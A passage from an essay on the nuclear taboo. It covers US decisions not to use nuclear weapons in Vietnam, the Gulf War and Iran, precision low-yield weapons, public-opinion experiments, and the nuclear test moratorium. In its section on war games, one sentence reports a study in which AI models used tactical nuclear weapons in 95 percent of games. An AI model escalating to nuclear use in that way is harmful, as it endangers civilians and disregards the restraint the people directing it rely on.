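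Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, and Rusk, by then secretary of state, objected on moral grounds as well. Both privately opposed ever using nuclear weapons first, although Rusk made a possible exception for a massive Soviet attack on western Europe. Much of the evidence for this is testimony from decades later. In April 1965 McNamara told reporters that inhibitions on using nuclear weapons were not overwhelming, then backed away from the remark after newspapers printed it. Tannenwald thinks the remark was a bluff.

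In 1966 four scientists, among them the physicists Freeman Dyson and Steven Weinberg, studied for the Pentagon whether nuclear weapons would be militarily useful in Vietnam. They found that airfields and bridges made good nuclear targets, but that enemy troops, who moved in small groups under forest cover, did not. They estimated that cutting the supply routes would take about 3,000 nuclear weapons a year. If the Soviet Union or China then armed the guerrillas with nuclear weapons, American bases would be far easier to hit than guerrilla camps. The scientists already opposed nuclear use and wanted to end loose talk about it, so their verdict fits the pattern from Korea. Edward Teller is an exception, because he promoted nuclear weapons all his life and still thought them useless against guerrillas.

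The most serious discussion of nuclear use under Johnson came in early 1968, when 15,000 to 20,000 North Vietnamese troops besieged some 6,000 American marines at Khe Sanh. General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, began a secret study of nuclear options. He expected few civilian deaths because the area was almost uninhabited, and he later wrote that a few small weapons might have ended the war quickly. Officials in Washington stopped the study because they feared a leak. Conventional bombers then dropped more than 100,000 tons of explosives on about five square miles, and the base held out.

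President Richard Nixon had fewer scruples. In 1969 his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, oversaw planning for Duck Hook, a massive attack on North Vietnam. Some aides, but not all, remembered the plans including nuclear options for blocking supply routes. Nixon cancelled the attack as large protests approached. He suggested in his memoirs that public opposition had undermined it, though one staff member recalled doubts about whether it would work. In April 1972 Nixon told Kissinger in a taped conversation that he would rather use the nuclear bomb than drown civilians by bombing dikes. Kissinger replied that it would be too much. Two weeks later Nixon told his advisers that they were obviously not going to use nuclear weapons, but should leave the threat hanging over North Vietnam.

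### The Gulf War of 1991

Iraq's army in Kuwait looked like a much better target because it was massed in open desert, away from most civilians. A small nuclear weapon could also have destroyed bunkers that conventional bombs might not reach. American planners studied nuclear responses to an Iraqi chemical or biological attack, and a few commentators called for using very small nuclear weapons to save lives.

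Senior officials hardly discussed using nuclear weapons against Iraq. When the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, asked about nuclear options, General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, answered, "Let's not even think about nukes." President George H. W. Bush decided in December 1990 that he would not retaliate with nuclear weapons even if Iraq used chemical ones, although his government let Iraq believe that he might. The White House chief of staff, John Sununu, reportedly said that "we just don't do things like that".

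These remarks are close to what a taboo should produce, but the war was a weak test. The coalition expected to win with conventional weapons, and did so easily. Powell writes in his memoirs that Cheney asked for a study anyway, and that it found that seriously damaging a single dispersed armoured division would take a considerable number of small nuclear weapons. Tannenwald accepts that the United States did not need the bomb, but argues that it had good conventional alternatives partly because decades of stigma had led governments to develop them.

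### Which explanations survive

Fear of an opponent's nuclear retaliation, the simplest form of deterrence, explains non-use poorly, since the United States did not use nuclear weapons against three opponents that had none. Britain did not use them against Argentina in 1982, and the Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using them. Deterrence explains more if it includes fear of a wider war, which clearly mattered in Vietnam.

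Nuclear weapons also failed to deter several attacks by states without them. *Nuclear Taboo and War Initiation* (Paul, 1995) lists China's intervention in Korea, North Vietnam's offensives, the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel in 1973, Argentina's invasion of the Falklands and Iraq's attacks on Israel in 1991. Tannenwald suggests that the attackers may have counted on the norm to protect them. North Vietnam apparently did not, since from August 1964 its leaders expected a nuclear attack, sent women and children to the countryside and planned for millions of casualties.

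A lack of suitable targets explains more than Tannenwald allows, particularly in Vietnam. It does not explain why officials stopped the Khe Sanh study before it could report on targets, or why Eisenhower, who thought he had a good target, complained about a taboo. Tannenwald argues that the norm partly caused the military obstacles, because reluctance to use nuclear weapons left armies unready to use them and made any nuclear use seem like a dangerous escalation. Her argument is plausible, but it makes her theory hard to refute, since evidence for a rival explanation can also count as evidence for hers.

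Whether the non-use of nuclear weapons is a tradition or a taboo depends on whose reasons count. Eisenhower and Nixon saw nothing inherently wrong with using the bomb but worried about how others would react. McNamara and Rusk thought using it was wrong, though Rusk made an exception for Europe. That exception matched official policy, because the United States planned throughout the Cold War to use nuclear weapons first if it was losing a war there. Goddard and Larkin report a dispute over whether a taboo can have exceptions at all. On a strict definition it cannot, and "tradition" then describes most of the presidential decisions better. The language of taboo was strongest in 1991, when the United States had the least to gain from using nuclear weapons.

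All this evidence is American. Tannenwald concedes that an open democracy may be an easy case for a norm.

### Threats over Ukraine and Iran

Russia's war in Ukraine has tested restraint in a government much less exposed to public opinion. Since the invasion of February 2022, President Vladimir Putin has threatened to use nuclear weapons to protect the existence of the Russian state, mainly to discourage the United States and Europe from helping Ukraine. E-International Relations' *From Hiroshima to Ukraine* notes that Russian officials also extended nuclear protection to the territory Russia had annexed. Russia lost the city of Kherson, the regional capital, within weeks of annexing the Kherson region in September 2022, but it did not use nuclear weapons.

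Each of the four explanations can account for why Russia has not used nuclear weapons in Ukraine. Ukraine's troops were spread out and offered few good targets. The United States warned of catastrophic consequences, and China, on which Russia increasingly depended, publicly opposed any nuclear use or threat. Without records of what Putin and his advisers said to each other, nobody can tell how much each consideration mattered. Russia's threats may also have weakened the norm by making nuclear use a normal subject of discussion, as an article in E-International Relations argues. However, Russia can gain from such threats only if other governments still see nuclear use as exceptional.

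The United States has fought Iran, another state without nuclear weapons. During Israel's war with Iran in June 2025, an American official would not rule out a nuclear strike on Fordow, a uranium enrichment plant buried under a mountain, according to Common Dreams (2025). Some officials doubted that conventional bombs could reach the plant, but the United States used them to attack it.

In February 2026 the United States and Israel began a larger war against Iran. On 7 April President Donald Trump threatened that a "whole civilization will die tonight", but he agreed to a ceasefire within hours (Al-Monitor, 2026). Vice President JD Vance had spoken of weapons that the United States had not yet used, and the White House denied that he meant nuclear ones. On 23 April Trump ruled out using nuclear weapons. *Trump Dismisses Using Nuclear Arms Against Iran as Talks Stall* (Davenport, 2026) quotes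 him as saying that nobody should ever be allowed to use one.

That statement supports the norm, but Trump's other explanations were about need. Al-Monitor's *Trump says US will not use nuclear weapon in Iran war* (2026) reports that he asked why he would use a nuclear weapon when the United States had already "decimated" Iran by conventional means. In mid-October he said "I wouldn't use nuclear. We don't have to", according to Political Wire's *Trump Rules Out Nuclear Weapons, Ground Troops in Iran* (2026). Israel National News' *Trump rules out nuclear strike on Iran* (2026) noted reports at the time that he might use the MOAB, a very large conventional bomb. A president's remarks to reporters are weaker evidence than minutes of private meetings. Taken at face value, though, these remarks leave open what Trump would do if conventional weapons failed.

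### Precision weapons and the reasons for restraint

Goddard and Larkin argue that the usual debate over whether deterrence or norms explain non-use leaves out differences within each side. Two people who both credit deterrence, or both credit norms, can expect opposite things from new weapons. Their example is the precise, low-yield nuclear weapon.

The Minuteman III, the main American land-based missile, carries a 300-kiloton warhead, which explodes with the force of 300,000 tons of TNT. Its estimated circular error probable, the radius around the target within which half of the warheads should land, is 120 to 200 metres. The B61-12, a guided bomb dropped from aircraft, has selectable yields of 0.3, 1.5, 10 and 50 kilotons and may have a circular error probable of less than five metres.

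Accuracy can replace explosive power because the distance at which a blast reaches a given pressure grows only with the cube root of the yield:

r ∝ Y^(1/3)

Cutting the yield 1,000-fold, from 300 kilotons to 0.3, reduces the distance at which the explosion produces a given blast pressure by a factor of only about ten, and the area exposed to that pressure by a factor of about a hundred. The B61-12's aiming error is at least 24 times smaller than the Minuteman's, so the bomb can still land close enough to destroy a hardened target.

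Goddard and Larkin cite an estimate by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press that an American strike on China's missile silos with Minuteman missiles would kill 3 to 4 million people. Precision weapons might reduce the deaths to as few as 700. The low figure assumes the weapons explode in the air, which limits fallout. The estimate dates from 2009, and China has since built hundreds of new silos. Even a small nuclear weapon would kill many people in a city, and the effects of fire and radiation are hard to predict anywhere.

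If the estimate is roughly right, its implications depend on why states have refrained from using nuclear weapons:

| Reason for restraint | Likely effect of precision weapons |
|---|---|
| Cost: leaders fear unacceptable damage in return | Use becomes more likely, because a limited strike may provoke only limited retaliation |
| Credibility: leaders believe that an enemy really would retaliate | Use becomes less likely, because a threat of limited retaliation is easier to believe |
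| Protection of civilians: nuclear weapons kill too many of them | Use becomes more likely, because fewer civilians would die |
| Taboo: nuclear weapons are unacceptable in themselves | Little changes, because a small nuclear weapon is still nuclear |

The laws of war forbid deliberate attacks on civilians and require that unintended civilian deaths not be excessive compared with the military gain. A nuclear strike on missile silos that kills 3 million people almost certainly fails this test, while one that kills 700 might pass. The norm could therefore stop forbidding such a strike even if everyone still accepted it and its wording stayed the same. A taboo on nuclear weapons forbids both strikes because it applies to the kind of weapon, regardless of the number of deaths.

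Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the American military, came close to testing this difference in 1965. He described imaginary weapons to State Department planners, including one that used a nuclear explosion only to propel conventional projectiles onto the battlefield. The planners rejected it, even when he proposed that the explosion take place in the United States, with only conventional effects in Vietnam. Cohen concluded that they objected to any nuclear explosion in war, whatever its effects. The planners gave up nothing by rejecting weapons that did not exist, and the account comes from Cohen's memoirs, but the episode is unusually direct evidence that some officials' objections did not depend on the number of casualties.

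A taboo could still weaken if people came to think that its justification no longer applied. Tannenwald places disproportionate destruction at the core of the taboo and accepts that technology may change it. Goddard and Larkin mainly object that research on non-use neglects this kind of argument, which they call contestation. People live with several norms at once and use one to challenge another. Opponents of nuclear weapons call them inhumane because they kill indiscriminately, and supporters of precision weapons can reply that theirs do not. In the 1980s the strategist Albert Wohlstetter answered American Catholic bishops similarly, arguing that more accurate weapons would reduce unintended killing.

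If such arguments succeeded, the distinction that matters could shift from nuclear versus conventional weapons to precise versus imprecise ones. The change might look like a minor dispute over whether the norm applies to a new weapon, as each new exception to the submarine rule did in 1939. Goddard and Larkin do not predict who will win, so their account of contestation is more useful as a warning than as a forecast. In *Five Questions on the Logic of Nuclear Nonuse*, Larkin and Goddard (2025) say that nobody knows how the new weapons will affect non-use.

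### The line and who can cross it

The norm forbids any nuclear explosion in war, so it has the simplicity that Schelling admired in "no gas". It does not forbid owning nuclear weapons, deploying them or threatening to use them. It also doesn't depend on the amount of destruction. The bombs dropped around Khe Sanh weighed several times the TNT equivalent of the Hiroshima bomb, yet nobody thought they had crossed the nuclear line. The gap in power between conventional and nuclear weapons has narrowed but not closed. The MOAB, a conventional bomb, explodes with the force of about 11 tons of TNT, compared with 300 tons for the nuclear B61-12 at its lowest setting.

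A violation would be very hard to hide. Other governments would detect a nuclear explosion within hours, and only nine states have the weapons. Nixon bombed Cambodia in secret from 1969, and Tannenwald sees little reason to think Nixon would have refrained from using nuclear weapons in Vietnam if he could have kept their use equally secret.

Few people can order a nuclear attack. In the United States the decision belongs to the president, so the officers who asked for nuclear weapons in Korea and Vietnam could not use them on their own authority. Eisenhower did give commanders advance permission to use them in a few narrow circumstances. Johnson kept this arrangement even as he attacked Barry Goldwater, his opponent in the 1964 election, for proposing to give field commanders more control over nuclear weapons.

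## What surveys and war games show about the nuclear taboo

The documents on presidential decisions cover a few people in one country and often fit more than one explanation. Political scientists have therefore looked for the taboo more directly, through survey experiments. They describe an invented crisis to many people, giving randomly chosen groups slightly different versions, and ask each person whether he or she would use a nuclear weapon. If two versions differ in only one detail, a large gap between the groups' answers shows the effect of that detail.

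If people treat nuclear use as taboo, their support for it should stay low however great its military advantage, whereas support should rise with that advantage if they are weighing the consequences.

### A strike on al-Qaeda

In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Press, Sagan and Valentino asked Americans about a strike on al-Qaeda and varied how well nuclear and conventional weapons would work. Al-Qaeda had no nuclear arsenal, so fear of nuclear retaliation could explain little of any reluctance to use nuclear weapons. Support for a nuclear strike rose sharply when nuclear weapons were better at destroying an important target. Respondents had some aversion to nuclear weapons, but it was weak, and few seemed to find their use unthinkable.

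People who opposed a nuclear strike mostly feared that it would set a precedent, and that other states might later use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. This reasoning fits a tradition of non-use better than a taboo.

### A war with Iran

Many people feel no obligation towards terrorists, so a strike on al-Qaeda is a fairly easy case for nuclear use. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) chose a harder case, a strike on a city full of civilians.

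Earlier polls suggested that Americans had turned against such attacks. In August 1945, 85 percent approved of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but by 2015, 46 percent thought it had been right, according to Stanford University's *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017). Sagan and Valentino doubted that these polls measured attitudes to nuclear weapons in general, because Japan had become an ally and none of the polls made people choose between killing foreign civilians and losing American soldiers.

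In July 2015 they put that choice to a representative sample of Americans. The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* (2017) describes the mock news article that respondents read. The United States imposes sanctions on Iran for violating a nuclear agreement, and Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier, killing 2,403 people, the same number as died at Pearl Harbor. The United States invades, but the fighting reaches a standstill after 10,000 American soldiers have died. The president can push on to Tehran, at a cost of 20,000 more American lives, or attack the city of Mashhad to shock Iran's government into surrender. Different groups read about different attacks on Mashhad:

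| Attack on Mashhad | Respondents who preferred it to continuing the invasion |
|---|---|
| Conventional, killing 100,000 civilians | 67% |
| Nuclear, killing 100,000 civilians | 55.6% |
| Nuclear, killing 2 million civilians | 47.7% |

The first two attacks have the same target, purpose and death toll, and differ only in the weapon, so the gap in support between them, 11.4 percentage points, measures how much the use of a nuclear weapon in itself put people off. About five-sixths of the initial 67 percent support remained, whereas almost none would have if everyone had held a taboo. The third attack would kill twenty times as many people as the second, but support for it was only 7.9 points lower.

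Even the 11.4 points may not all come from a taboo, since some respondents may have worried about fallout or about setting a precedent. But the experiment could also miss a taboo among the third of respondents who rejected the conventional attack. They objected to destroying a city by any means, so their answers don't show whether they considered a nuclear attack worse.

Sagan and Valentino also asked whether respondents would approve if the president ordered the attack, even if they would have chosen otherwise themselves. Just over 59 percent would have approved of a nuclear strike, whether it killed 100,000 people or 2 million.

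Many respondents favoured a nuclear strike even when they could choose a diplomatic end to the war. *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* (Preble, 2017) describes another version with a peace deal, under which Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, would lose political power but remain a spiritual leader and escape prosecution. In this version, 41.1 percent of respondents chose the deal, but 40.3 percent still preferred to kill 100,000 civilians with a nuclear weapon. Sagan and Valentino attribute much of the support for a strike to a desire for retribution. A large majority of those who favoured a nuclear strike held ordinary Iranians partly responsible for it because they had not overthrown their government.

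### From 100 soldiers to 40,000

In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) used a similar Iran story but varied American losses, instead of fixing them at 20,000 deaths, to see how support changes with the stakes. In autumn 2024 they surveyed 2,957 American adults online, with roughly equal numbers of men and women and of Democrats and Republicans. About half considered a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and the others considered one that would kill 2 million.

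When the story gave no figure for American deaths, about one person in seven chose the nuclear strike, whether it was the smaller or the larger one. When the story predicted 40,000 American deaths, support reached 50 percent for the smaller strike and 35.9 percent for the larger one. Support for the smaller strike rose by about 36 points when the United States had more to gain, which is hard to reconcile with a widespread taboo. Some people may still have held one, since half of the respondents rejected the smaller strike with 40,000 soldiers' lives at stake, but some of them may have cared more about the number of dead Iranians than about the weapon.

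These answers do not look like careful calculation either. More than a fifth of respondents preferred a nuclear strike even when continuing the war would kill only 100 Americans. Slovic and colleagues also compared a strike that would cut American deaths from 20,000 to 12,000 with one that would cut them from 8,000 to zero. Both would save 8,000 soldiers, but fewer people supported the first. In the researchers' explanation, each additional death affects people less emotionally, so reducing losses to zero feels like a greater achievement than the same reduction from a higher total.

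Slovic and colleagues scored people's punitiveness using eight opinions, including support for the death penalty and belief that some people deserve to suffer. The highest-scoring group was almost five times as likely as the lowest to support a nuclear strike. Among Republicans, 43.5 percent supported the smaller strike, compared with 20.6 percent of Democrats, but the difference disappeared among the most punitive members of each party. Women supported nuclear strikes more often than men in all ten versions of the story in which a strike would have reduced a stated number of American deaths to zero. Men were more supportive than women when the story did not mention such deaths, which suggests that concern for soldiers explains many of the women's answers.

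Later in the survey, Slovic and colleagues let everyone choose either strike or continuing the ground war. Among people who had first seen only the strike that would kill 2 million, total support for nuclear use rose once they could choose the less deadly one. This suggests that some people who reject a very destructive strike will accept a smaller one, which bears directly on precise, low-yield nuclear weapons. Among people who had first seen the smaller strike, total support barely changed, from 31.6 to 32.2 percent.

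The levels of support in these surveys are less reliable than the differences within them. Sagan and Valentino found 55.6 percent support for a strike that would kill 100,000 Iranians to save 20,000 soldiers, while Slovic and colleagues found 50 percent support for a strike that would save twice as many soldiers. Their samples and scenarios differed, and opinion may have changed between 2015 and 2024. Both surveys were done before the United States and Iran went to war.

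### Other countries

In *Kettles of Hawks*, Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2022) surveyed people in four nuclear-armed countries to test whether Americans were unusually willing to use nuclear weapons, as some scholars suspected. Israelis were the most willing to support nuclear use or attacks on civilians, and the British were the least willing. The French and Americans were in between, at about the same level.

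In all four countries, a majority or near-majority supported using nuclear weapons when they were more effective than conventional ones, and support fell as expected civilian deaths rose. Absolute prohibitions on nuclear use or on targeting civilians had little effect on opinion.

Another set of experiments in the United States and India, described in Lawfare, varied which country used a nuclear weapon. Respondents were no less supportive of a strike by an ally or partner than of one by their own government. Between 37 and 54 percent supported nuclear use by a foreign country. A leader who expects condemnation from allied publics may therefore be overestimating it. But none of the targets in these scenarios had nuclear weapons, so they could not have retaliated against the respondents' own country with them.

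Russians answered very differently when Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco asked them about a conflict with NATO. Most rejected even a demonstration explosion, which a government would set off as a warning rather than to destroy a target. People who weigh only the immediate deaths should find such an explosion much easier to accept than an attack on a city, so this result looks more like evidence of a taboo than most of the Western results do.

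However, the Russian survey described a conflict with NATO, which has nuclear weapons, while the Western surveys described opponents without any, Iran and al-Qaeda. Russians may have rejected a demonstration explosion because they feared it would lead to nuclear war. A fair comparison would need the same story in each country. Some Russians may also hesitate to tell a stranger what they think about their government's nuclear weapons, though it is unclear in which direction this would bias their answers.

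In the widest recent survey, reported in *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy*, Sukin, Rodriguez and Herzog (2026) questioned 27,250 people in 24 countries on six continents. They too concluded that publics do not take categorical positions on nuclear weapons. The same person can support some policies that favour the weapons and others that oppose them. The survey was not an experiment, so it is better evidence of what people believe in general than of what would change their minds in a crisis.

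### How the question affects the answer

Charli Carpenter, who had criticised claims that the torture norm was dying, thought the Iran experiment made Americans look more ruthless than they are. In *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020), she and Alexander Montgomery repeated a central part of the experiment with changes. They objected mainly that Sagan and Valentino had forced people to choose between killing civilians and continuing a bloody ground war.

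UMass Amherst's *Americans Would Oppose War Crimes in a War with Iran* reports that most people rejected both options when Carpenter and Montgomery let them answer in their own words. They preferred negotiation, withdrawal or air attacks on military targets. Over 80 percent agreed at least somewhat that civilians should never be the object of attack, and those who agreed were less likely to approve of the strike. Asking people to think about law and ethics first made them much less likely to support attacking the city, whether or not they knew the law or accepted the principle.

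The order of the questions also affected people's answers about the law. In a related paper, *Breaking Bad*, Carpenter and Montgomery asked whether bombing civilians was legal. People who had already considered the Iran story were much more likely to say yes than people who got the legal question first, so a survey can alter the beliefs it is meant to measure.

In *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, Sagan and Valentino stood by their conclusion that most Americans do not treat the first use of nuclear weapons as taboo when an enemy has provoked them and soldiers' lives are at stake. The two pairs of researchers were partly measuring different things. Open-ended answers show what people would want from their government, which in a real war would usually have more than two choices, while a forced choice shows what they would accept if the alternatives looked bad. Carpenter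 and Montgomery's results also concern the protection of civilians more than the special status of nuclear weapons, so they offer only indirect support for a nuclear taboo.

Sagan and Valentino's 2025 study, *Atomic Arguments and Counter-Arguments*, tested whether reminders that lower support for nuclear use still do so when people also hear counterarguments. They presented arguments for and against nuclear use together, as people would hear them in a public debate. *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, published by CISAC, Sagan's research centre at Stanford, reports that counterarguments largely cancelled the effect of most messages. A warning that American nuclear use would encourage other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies still reduced support after people had heard the other side, and its effect was much larger than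 that of legal and moral arguments.

This finding gives reason to be less optimistic than Carpenter and Montgomery, who reminded people about law and ethics without also presenting a case for the strike. It also agrees with the 2013 al-Qaeda study, in which opponents of nuclear use cited precedent more than morality. Goddard and Larkin report other experiments in which information about the disadvantages of nuclear use lowered support and made moral reasoning more prominent, so fear of consequences and moral objections may reinforce each other. Similarly, they note that drawing attention to the consequences of nuclear use under international law seemed to make people think more about humanitarian harm.

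### From citizens to leaders

Citizens do not decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, so their opinions matter only if leaders share them or worry about them. There is some evidence that leaders worry. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) cites experiments in which Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo questioned members of the Israeli parliament. The politicians were more willing to use military force when the public favoured it, because they feared the political consequences of defying public opinion. The experiments concerned military force in general, but if the same is true of nuclear weapons, leaders face one less restraint when the public would approve of using them. Sagan and Valentino concluded that American opinion was unlikely to seriously constrain a president considering a nuclear strike.

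But the people surveyed did not hear the debate that a real crisis would probably start. Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* notes that the Joint Chiefs of Staff did not take a side in the fictional story, and expects foreign policy experts to speak out against a nuclear strike as soon as anyone seriously proposed one. The 2025 study suggests that some of the public would listen if these experts warned about precedent. A president could also campaign for a strike, and many Americans said they would support a decision they would not have made themselves.

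A more basic weakness of invented crises is that survey respondents face no consequences for choosing a nuclear strike. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that such scenarios lack real political stakes and context. Sagan and Valentino, by contrast, call their experiment a conservative test because it cannot recreate the urgency and emotion of 1945, which would presumably increase support for nuclear use. Both effects are plausible. A real war would bring more anger, but whoever made the decision would also have to live with the deaths and the blame. Nobody can tell from the surveys which would matter more.

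War games come somewhat closer to real decisions, because players argue with one another and have to deal with the consequences of their choices. Reid Pauly studied games that American elites played during the Cold War. According to Goddard and Larkin's summary, the players worried about both retaliation and the effects of fighting immorally, including a reputation for warmongering. By contrast, recent AI models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). But Pauly's players knew that nobody would die, and their generation had grown up with different fears. Their reasons also mixed strategy with morality, much like those in the memoranda on Korea and Vietnam, so the games do not show whether a taboo restrained them.

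The games help explain how leaders could follow a norm that many citizens would let them break. A leader who fears being seen as a warmonger has to think about allies, rivals and later generations as well as voters. Expected blame helped to restrain Eisenhower, and it can restrain a leader even if the leader overestimates it. The surveys cannot rule out this restraint because their questions are mostly about what people would choose or approve, and seldom about what they think others would blame them for.

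A norm that depends on expected blame is more fragile than one that leaders and citizens have internalised, because better information could weaken it. A president who read these surveys might conclude that much of the public in the United States, and perhaps in allied countries, would accept a nuclear strike on an enemy without nuclear weapons. The fear of setting a precedent would remain, and that objection held up best when Sagan and Valentino showed people both sides of the argument.

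## The moratorium on nuclear test explosions

Governments have not used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, but they have exploded more than 2,000 of them in tests. For decades testing was a routine part of owning the weapons. The five major nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) stopped between 1990 and 1996, and none has openly tested since, although the treaty that bans testing has never come into force. Unlike the norm against nuclear use, which grew up around weapons that one country had used twice, the norm against testing had to end an established practice that military planners and weapons scientists valued.

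### From routine testing to a moratorium

The Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for the test ban, counts 2,056 tests by eight countries in *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats*:

| Country | Known tests | Last known test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,030 | 1992 |
| Soviet Union | 715 | 1990 |
| France | 210 | 1996 |
| Britain | 45 | 1991 |
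| China | 45 | 1996 |
| North Korea | 6 | 2017 |
| India | 3 | 1998 |
| Pakistan | 2 | 1998 |

An earlier moratorium had failed. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated a ban, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States followed within weeks. Both countries were still developing their main weapons, and they had no reliable way other than testing to find out whether a new design worked.

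President John F. Kennedy then sought a complete ban, but he and the Soviet government could not agree on the number of on-site inspections. In 1963 they settled for a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. This was easier to accept because governments could still test underground, where about three-quarters of all known tests took place. President Jimmy Carter tried again for a complete ban from 1977, but relations with the Soviet Union collapsed after it invaded Afghanistan.

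The moratorium that lasted began with a protest movement in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union had conducted 468 of its tests. The protesters pressed Moscow to close the Semipalatinsk test site, and in October 1991 the Soviet government announced a one-year pause. American campaigners persuaded members of Congress from both parties to demand a matching pause. President George H. W. Bush objected but signed the American pause into law in October 1992 as part of a spending bill, and vowed to reverse it the following year. He lost the election a month later. Workers in Nevada had nearly finished preparing another test, called Icecap, whose tower was still standing decades later near the crater left by the last American explosion.

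President Bill Clinton extended the pause in 1993 and decided to pursue a worldwide treaty. States without nuclear weapons had unusual leverage because the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which they had renounced such weapons, was due for renewal in 1995. They agreed to extend it indefinitely, partly in return for a promise to finish a test ban by the end of 1996. France and China used the remaining time to complete their test programmes. India opposed the final text of the test ban, so its supporters took it to the United Nations General Assembly, which approved it by 158 votes to 3.

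### A treaty that never came into force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits any nuclear explosion, however small. During the negotiations, the nuclear powers considered allowing very small explosions but disagreed about how small. In 1995 the Clinton administration decided to insist on zero, which avoided the argument much as "no gas" had. All five powers understand the treaty to forbid any explosion that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. Subcritical experiments, in which scientists use conventional explosives to compress nuclear material without starting such a reaction, remain legal.

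The treaty cannot come into force until all 44 states listed in an annex ratify it, so each of them has a veto. Nine ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Support elsewhere is nearly universal. Tonga's ratification in 2026 brought the total to 179, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

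The treaty still has some legal effect. A state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its purpose while ratification is pending, and in 2016 the five powers declared that a nuclear test would do so. However, this duty normally ends when a state makes clear that it does not intend to join, and in 2018 the first Trump administration announced that it would not seek ratification. The Arms Control Association maintains that the United States is still bound, but a government that wanted to test could dispute this.

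Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons testing* notes that each of the five powers has also declared its own moratorium. American behaviour shows that these declarations do not depend on the treaty. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, after a debate centred on whether the United States could maintain its weapons without tests and whether cheating could be detected. The United States still did not resume testing, under presidents of both parties. Law helped to define the limit, but it cannot be the main reason three of the five have kept to it.

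### India, Pakistan and North Korea

Ten nuclear tests took place between September 1996, when the treaty opened for signature, and the end of 2017. *House Of Cards?* (Williams and Horschig, 2024), a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, attributes two to India, two to Pakistan and six to North Korea.

India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and Pakistan responded with its own tests later that month. The UN Security Council condemned both countries, American law required economic sanctions, and Japan suspended new aid. Pakistan suffered more because it depended heavily on foreign loans, and it nearly defaulted on its debts. But the United States began waiving sanctions within months and lifted most of what remained in September 2001, when it wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. In 2008 the main suppliers of nuclear technology opened trade to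 India after India repeated its promise not to test. Testing again would have put that trade at risk and could have hurt India more than the response to its 1998 tests had.

India and Pakistan both declared moratoria soon after their tests. India's government said that it had the data it needed. K. Santhanam, a scientist who had helped run the Indian tests, disputed this in 2009, claiming that the hydrogen bomb had been much less powerful than announced. If he was right, India has had a strong military reason to test again, so its restraint is better evidence that the norm works than the restraint of a country with little left to learn from testing. Fear that Pakistan would test in response may also restrain India, since Pakistan has promised only not to be the first in the region to resume.

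North Korea was punished far more heavily. The Security Council has adopted nearly a dozen sets of sanctions since the country's first test in 2006. The early sanctions focused on weapons and luxury goods, but those adopted in 2016 and 2017 cut off most of the country's legal exports, including coal, textiles and seafood. Recorded exports fell by more than 80 percent in 2018. By then North Korea had tested five more times, the last and largest in September 2017.

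In April 2018 Kim Jong Un announced that North Korea no longer needed nuclear tests, and a month later it blew up tunnels at its test site in front of foreign journalists. He may have believed the tests were no longer needed, because the last explosion was powerful enough to suggest a working thermonuclear weapon. He was also preparing to meet President Trump, and China had become much less tolerant of the tests. In January 2020 Kim said that he no longer felt obliged to keep the moratorium, but North Korea has not held a nuclear test since. Sanctions alone do not explain this well, since North Korea kept testing for eleven years despite them. The sanctions may also be weakening. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the mandate for the UN experts who monitored them, and Williams and Horschig doubt that the Security Council would agree to condemn another test.

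### Stockpile stewardship as a substitute

The United States could stop testing because it developed another way to look after its weapons. Their plutonium, explosives and electronics age, and before 1992 scientists could settle doubts about a design by exploding a device. Under the stockpile stewardship programme, scientists simulate explosions on supercomputers and check the simulations against records of past tests. Subcritical experiments in Nevada and laboratory studies of matter at very high temperatures and pressures supply new data. Each year the directors of the three weapons laboratories and the commander of American nuclear forces assess the stockpile and advise whether any problem requires a nuclear test, and so far none has.

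The programme is still growing. A company in Albuquerque is building a fusion facility that, by the end of the decade, should expose weapon parts to some of the stresses of a nuclear blast, according to *America Leans on Fusion Breakthroughs to Turbocharge Its Nuclear Weapon Arsenal* (2026), a nuclear-news repost of a Wall Street Journal report.

Stewardship replaces testing much better when a country is maintaining old designs than when it is proving new ones. The US National Academy of Sciences concluded in 2012 that even experienced nuclear powers were unlikely to deploy new types of strategic weapon far outside their past designs without several tests of more than a kiloton (1,000 tons of TNT). Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser to Trump, has called for testing new weapons for reliability and safety. His case becomes stronger as the United States moves from maintaining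 old warheads to designing new ones, a shift the Trump administration has allowed.

What a country could learn depends on the size of the explosion. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, reports the 2012 study's estimates for small tests, to which the last row adds its conclusion about larger ones:

| Size of test | Main military uses |
|---|---|
| Barely above zero | Safety tests, corrections to computer models, checks on some simple designs |
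| Under 100 tons | Safety tests, development of low-yield fission weapons |
| 100 tons to 1 kiloton | Improved implosion designs, final tests of compact weapons |
| Several kilotons or more, usually in a series | New types of strategic weapon |

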